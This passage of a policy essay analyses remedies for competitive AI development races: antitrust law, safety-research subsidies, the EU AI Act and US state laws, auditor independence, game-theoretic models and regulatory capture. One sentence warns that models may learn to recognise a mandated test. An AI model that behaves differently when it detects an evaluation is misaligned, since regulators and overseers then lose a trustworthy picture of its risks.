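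Competition law allows some joint research. A 1984 American law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a research venture against any harm to competition, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages if they lose a case. The main danger is that companies will use a venture to agree to do less, as the Justice Department accused American carmakers of doing in 1969.

An agreement to slow down carries much more legal risk, because it limits what competitors offer their customers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A shared testing standard might survive a legal challenge more easily than a shared release date. European law allows some restrictions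 that benefit consumers, but the companies must show that the restriction is necessary and leaves enough competition.

Insurance might offer a partial way around this. Trout notes that an American law exempts insurers from much of federal competition law, though not if they organise a boycott. A mutual insurer could probably require its members to take certain precautions, but it couldn't shut out a laboratory arbitrarily. It is unclear whether the exemption would protect a requirement that slowed every member's releases.

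Companies may, however, jointly ask the government for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against trucking companies. This freedom therefore applies whether companies want the rule to make everyone safer or to hurt their competitors.

### Public money for safety research

Governments can pay for research that companies neglect because others would share the benefit. In the four-firm example with full leaks, each firm counts only a quarter of the harm. With a 75% subsidy, each would also pay only a quarter of the cost, and together they would spend the efficient 10.

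The same subsidy makes society worse off if the firms keep their findings secret. Each firm then spends 10 on research instead of 5, mostly to discover what the others already know. Harm falls from 20 to 10, but research spending rises from 20 to 40, so the total cost to society rises from 40 to 50. A government should therefore pay for findings that other developers can use, with exceptions for those that would help attackers.

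Companies may also label other work as safety research to get the money. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that about a quarter of the research spending that Chinese firms reported under one tax scheme was really other expenses. The boundary between safety research and other work would be hard to police in AI, where making a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell.

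Grants to universities and non-profits avoid some of this problem. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million programme for research on keeping AI systems under control. That is very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers have announced for data centres. Outside researchers also need access to the best models, and companies can refuse it. Cheaper safety research does not reduce the reward for being first, so a laboratory may have better tests and still not take the time to run them.

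### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American law. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can order a developer to withdraw a model and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

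A voluntary code explains how to comply. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria. Meta refused to sign. The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

Most of the duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the penalty cannot exceed $1 million even after an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. On its own, a penalty so small relative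 to the harm gives a company little reason to take care, though victims may still sue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

None of these laws limits how fast companies may develop AI, though they can delay a release if a company finds a danger or hasn't finished its report. They mainly address customers' and regulators' lack of information. Schwarcz and Wolff favour this approach because incident reports would show which precautions work and help insurers set their prices.

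Neither state law makes developers hire an outside auditor, though the voluntary White House Accord does. How well audits work depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it wasn't. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work, the reports became much more accurate and the factories polluted less.

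Detailed rules may also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected. A law requiring a particular test, for example, might keep companies running it long after their models had learned to recognise it.

### Penalties for speed

A speed limit shared by all developers would act on two causes of the race, the reward for being first and the hazard externality. In Gan's model, such a limit cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. But slower progress also delays the benefits of a technology, and when the danger is small, the harm from delay may outweigh the gain in safety.

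*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem with a game much like the one in the £2 experiment. In the paper's game, the first developer to finish wins the prize, an unsafe developer advances s steps for each step a safe one takes, and an unsafe winner loses everything with probability p. Payoffs are averaged per round, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast is worth 1.5 times as much.

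Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if (1 − p)s is greater than 1, or equivalently if p is below 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, this limit is 33%. But a developer whose rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe earns more by being safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, developers tend to take risks although they would all be better off if none did.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though this also slowed the safe developers somewhat. Between the two limits, these penalties reduced unsafe choices. Below 33%, a penalty that slowed the rival a lot and the safe developer only a little also reduced unsafe choices, which left the developers worse off. Rewards that helped safe developers go faster did not have this drawback, but between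 the limits they mostly worked less well than penalties, unless they added much more speed than they took away. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high.

The 33% limit holds only if a disaster harms no one but the developer. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses of d times the prize, unsafe development would be better for society only when p was below (1 − 1/s)/(1 + d). With d at 10, the limit falls from 33% to 3%. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies mostly to products whose failures mainly hurt the company that makes them, and much less to possible catastrophes.

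### When rules keep rivals out

A company may support a costly rule because it would hurt competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule would prevent harm of 8 and cost each company 10 to follow. A small company with a profit of 6 would close rather than pay. If the market leader gained 15 from the small company's customers, it would be better off by 5 and would support the rule, even though the rule costs more than the harm it prevents.

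American toy safety law shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some because of lead paint. Congress responded with a law that made toymakers pay independent laboratories to test their products. Regulators then allowed Mattel to use its own laboratories, while small companies that had never sold a dangerous toy had to pay for outside tests. Congress relaxed the rules for small producers in 2011.

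Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, as websites were more likely to drop smaller ones.

Most of the cost of an AI safety report or audit is fixed, so it is a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at one that earns $50 million. California's revenue threshold spares small companies most of this cost. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially if it copies one from a leader.

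Fewer competitors may also mean a slower race. In Gan's model, two laboratories were less dangerous than three, so a rule that drove one out could make people safer while raising prices. But in Polborn's model, losing a competitor could make the race more dangerous. A leader's self-interest in a rule is therefore a reason to check what the rule would prevent and whom it would exclude, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

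### Which remedy acts on which distortion

The table assumes that governments enforce each remedy reasonably well.

| Remedy | Care that customers can't see | Harm to outsiders | Fixed costs and spillovers | Reward for being first | Shared catastrophe | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Yes | Yes, up to what the firm can pay | No | Only if set above the usual level | Up to what the firm can pay | Firms hold back worthwhile products |
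| Compulsory insurance against catastrophes | Partly, through the insurer's conditions | Up to the insured amount | Yes, if one insurer covers all developers | Only if premiums rise with speed | Up to the insured amount | Overpriced cover deters useful work |
| Joint safety research | No | No | Yes | No | No | Companies agree to do less research |
| Subsidies for safety research | No | No | Yes, if others can use the findings | No | No | Firms duplicate research or relabel other spending |
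| Easier switching between suppliers | No | No | No | Yes | No | Firms wait for each other to take the risk |
| Required reports and audits | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Fixed costs drive out small firms, and tests go out of date |
| Common limit on speed | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Useful products arrive late when the danger is small |
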